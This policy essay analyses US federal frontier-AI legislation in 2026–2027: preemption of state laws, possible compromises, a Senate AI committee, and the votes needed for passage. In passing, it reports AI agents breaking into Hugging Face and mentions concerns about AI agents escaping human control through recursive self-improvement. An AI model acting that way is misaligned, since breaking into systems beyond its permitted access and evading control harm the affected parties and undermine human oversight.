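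A main purpose of the July bill was to make AI rules uniform nationwide. Its sponsors' summary promised national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Trahan issued the November revision in her own name. Obernolte, Houchin and Franklin do not appear to have endorsed it, and accepting it would require them to give up much of what they said the bill was for. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act shows that a federal minimum can win a Republican's support, but one House member is little evidence of what Republican senators would accept.

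Another argument for one standard is that a well-designed federal law can adapt without help from the states. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, called the July bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He liked that it leaves technical judgments to licensed independent verification organizations instead of writing detailed standards into law. These organizations could update their tests quickly, but they could not extend the law to companies it does not cover, which states might want to do.

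A federal floor might also create less extra paperwork than its opponents expect. All three state laws let officials accept a suitable federal rule in place of some or all of the state's requirements, and the July bill's deadline for incident reports is at least as strict as theirs. If all three states accepted the federal rule, a developer could write one report and send it to both the federal government and New York.

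Federal minimum standards would give companies much of the uniformity they want, but not the certainty, because a state could refuse to accept the federal rule or pass a stricter law the next year. The risk is greatest for rules on training, which a developer cannot easily follow in one state alone.

### What the two sides could trade

The most natural compromise is for Congress to set a ceiling for some rules and a floor for others. It could bar states from dictating how companies train models but let states require faster reports or more frequent audits than federal law does. Republicans would get uniformity where differing rules would be most burdensome, and states would give up a power they have used little in any of the three frontier laws.

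Democrats could also accept more preemption in return for stronger federal powers. Bullock has suggested overriding state rules only on subjects that federal rules cover, and Trahan's proposed power to order corrections would make that trade more attractive to people who think federal enforcement is too weak. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, another of the July sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Stronger powers could lose Republican votes, however, so sponsors would have to offer enough preemption to compensate.

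Sponsors have limited room to bargain over child safety because the July bill already exempts state laws that protect minors from AI. Removing the exemption would provoke the kind of opposition that helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Sponsors could instead attach a federal child-safety bill to win votes, but they would then have to decide whether states could set stricter standards than that bill's, too.

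The July text has no separate exemption for common law claims such as negligence. Adding one would reassure people who want victims to be able to sue, without creating new paperwork. Companies would probably resist a new federal right to sue much more strongly than this exemption.

Congress could override stricter state laws temporarily, then leave the federal rules in place as a minimum. For example, a bill signed on July 1, 2027 could override state frontier rules for three years but make the federal duties permanent. States could add stricter rules again from July 1, 2030, and the federal minimum would stay in force. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended both the override and the federal duties after three years. A temporary override with permanent duties would give companies uniform rules while the rules were new, and states would regain their authority without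 another vote in Congress. Companies might still push to extend the override, as happened with the ban on internet access taxes.

### Which committee would write the law?

Several Democratic senators want a new committee on AI. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee starting with the next Congress (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for one to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

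John Hickenlooper of Colorado raised the idea during the contest to lead Senate Democrats. In a November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Schumer's challenger, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, he wrote that a select committee could "complement" the existing ones (Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026)). He asked both men for a plan they could start on their first day, including outside evaluations of AI models and measures against cyber and biological risks.

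Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted to make developers liable for the risks they create and to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

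A select committee would consist only of senators, and the Senate could let it write bills, as it does with its Select Committee on Intelligence. A joint committee has members from both chambers but usually studies a subject and leaves the bills to other committees. Van Hollen's joint committee could help the House and Senate agree on a draft, but it would not replace the committees that already handle AI unless Congress gave it unusual powers.

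Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has objected to a new committee. His committee has the best claim to the subject. It oversees interstate commerce, science and technology policy, and agencies including the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025). In the House, the FRONTIER Act is already before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Other committees could claim parts of a bill, such as liability (Judiciary) or testing by the national laboratories (Energy).

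A new committee could bring those parts together and give senators time to learn the subject. But it would need members, staff and rules, and the existing committees would have to agree on what to hand over. Given how much text members have already drafted, it would probably be quicker for the Commerce Committee to write the frontier bill and for a select committee to handle hearings and longer-term questions.

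Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that Schumer made a serious mistake in 2023 by doing much of the Senate's AI work in private. They objected to the off-the-record meetings at the time. Open hearings would let outsiders test companies' claims about what a safety rule would cost, although classified evidence about weapons would still need private sessions.

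### What the new majorities can do in 2027

With Democrats in control of Congress, Republican leaders will no longer be able to bring a bare moratorium on state AI laws to the floor of either chamber, as they did in the House in 2025. Democrats will also choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and be able to subpoena AI companies.

Passing a law is much harder. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, more than the 53 counted on the morning after the election. With 56, they would need four Republican votes to end debate on a bill and, if every senator voted, 11 to override a veto.

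Democrats would also need to stay united. Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Hickenlooper wants to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, and Van Hollen supports banning it where it could let AI agents escape human control. If three members of the Democratic caucus rejected a reporting and audit bill as too weak, its sponsors would need seven Republicans instead of four. Adding a ban to win back those three votes could lose a larger number of Republican votes.

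Democrats could fund an AI safety office through a budget reconciliation bill without any Republican votes, but the Byrd rule would keep them from using that bill to make companies report incidents. They could attach a frontier AI bill to the annual defense bill, but the defense bill needs 60 Senate votes, and the president would have to sign either one.

Trump has asked Congress for a single national standard and ordered his officials to challenge state laws, so he has more reason to veto a bill that leaves stricter state laws in force than one that blocks them. Public opinion may not change his mind. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, but people can want guardrails without having a view on whether states should be able to add their own.

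In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard is possible. That seems right, partly because if Congress does nothing, the three state frontier laws would stay in force and other states could pass their own. Members who mainly want to protect state authority can therefore wait, while supporters of a single standard need Congress to pass a bill.

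Democrats who want emergency powers over dangerous models also need a federal law, because no state can substitute for a clear federal procedure for suspending a model nationwide. They are the most likely to accept some preemption in return.
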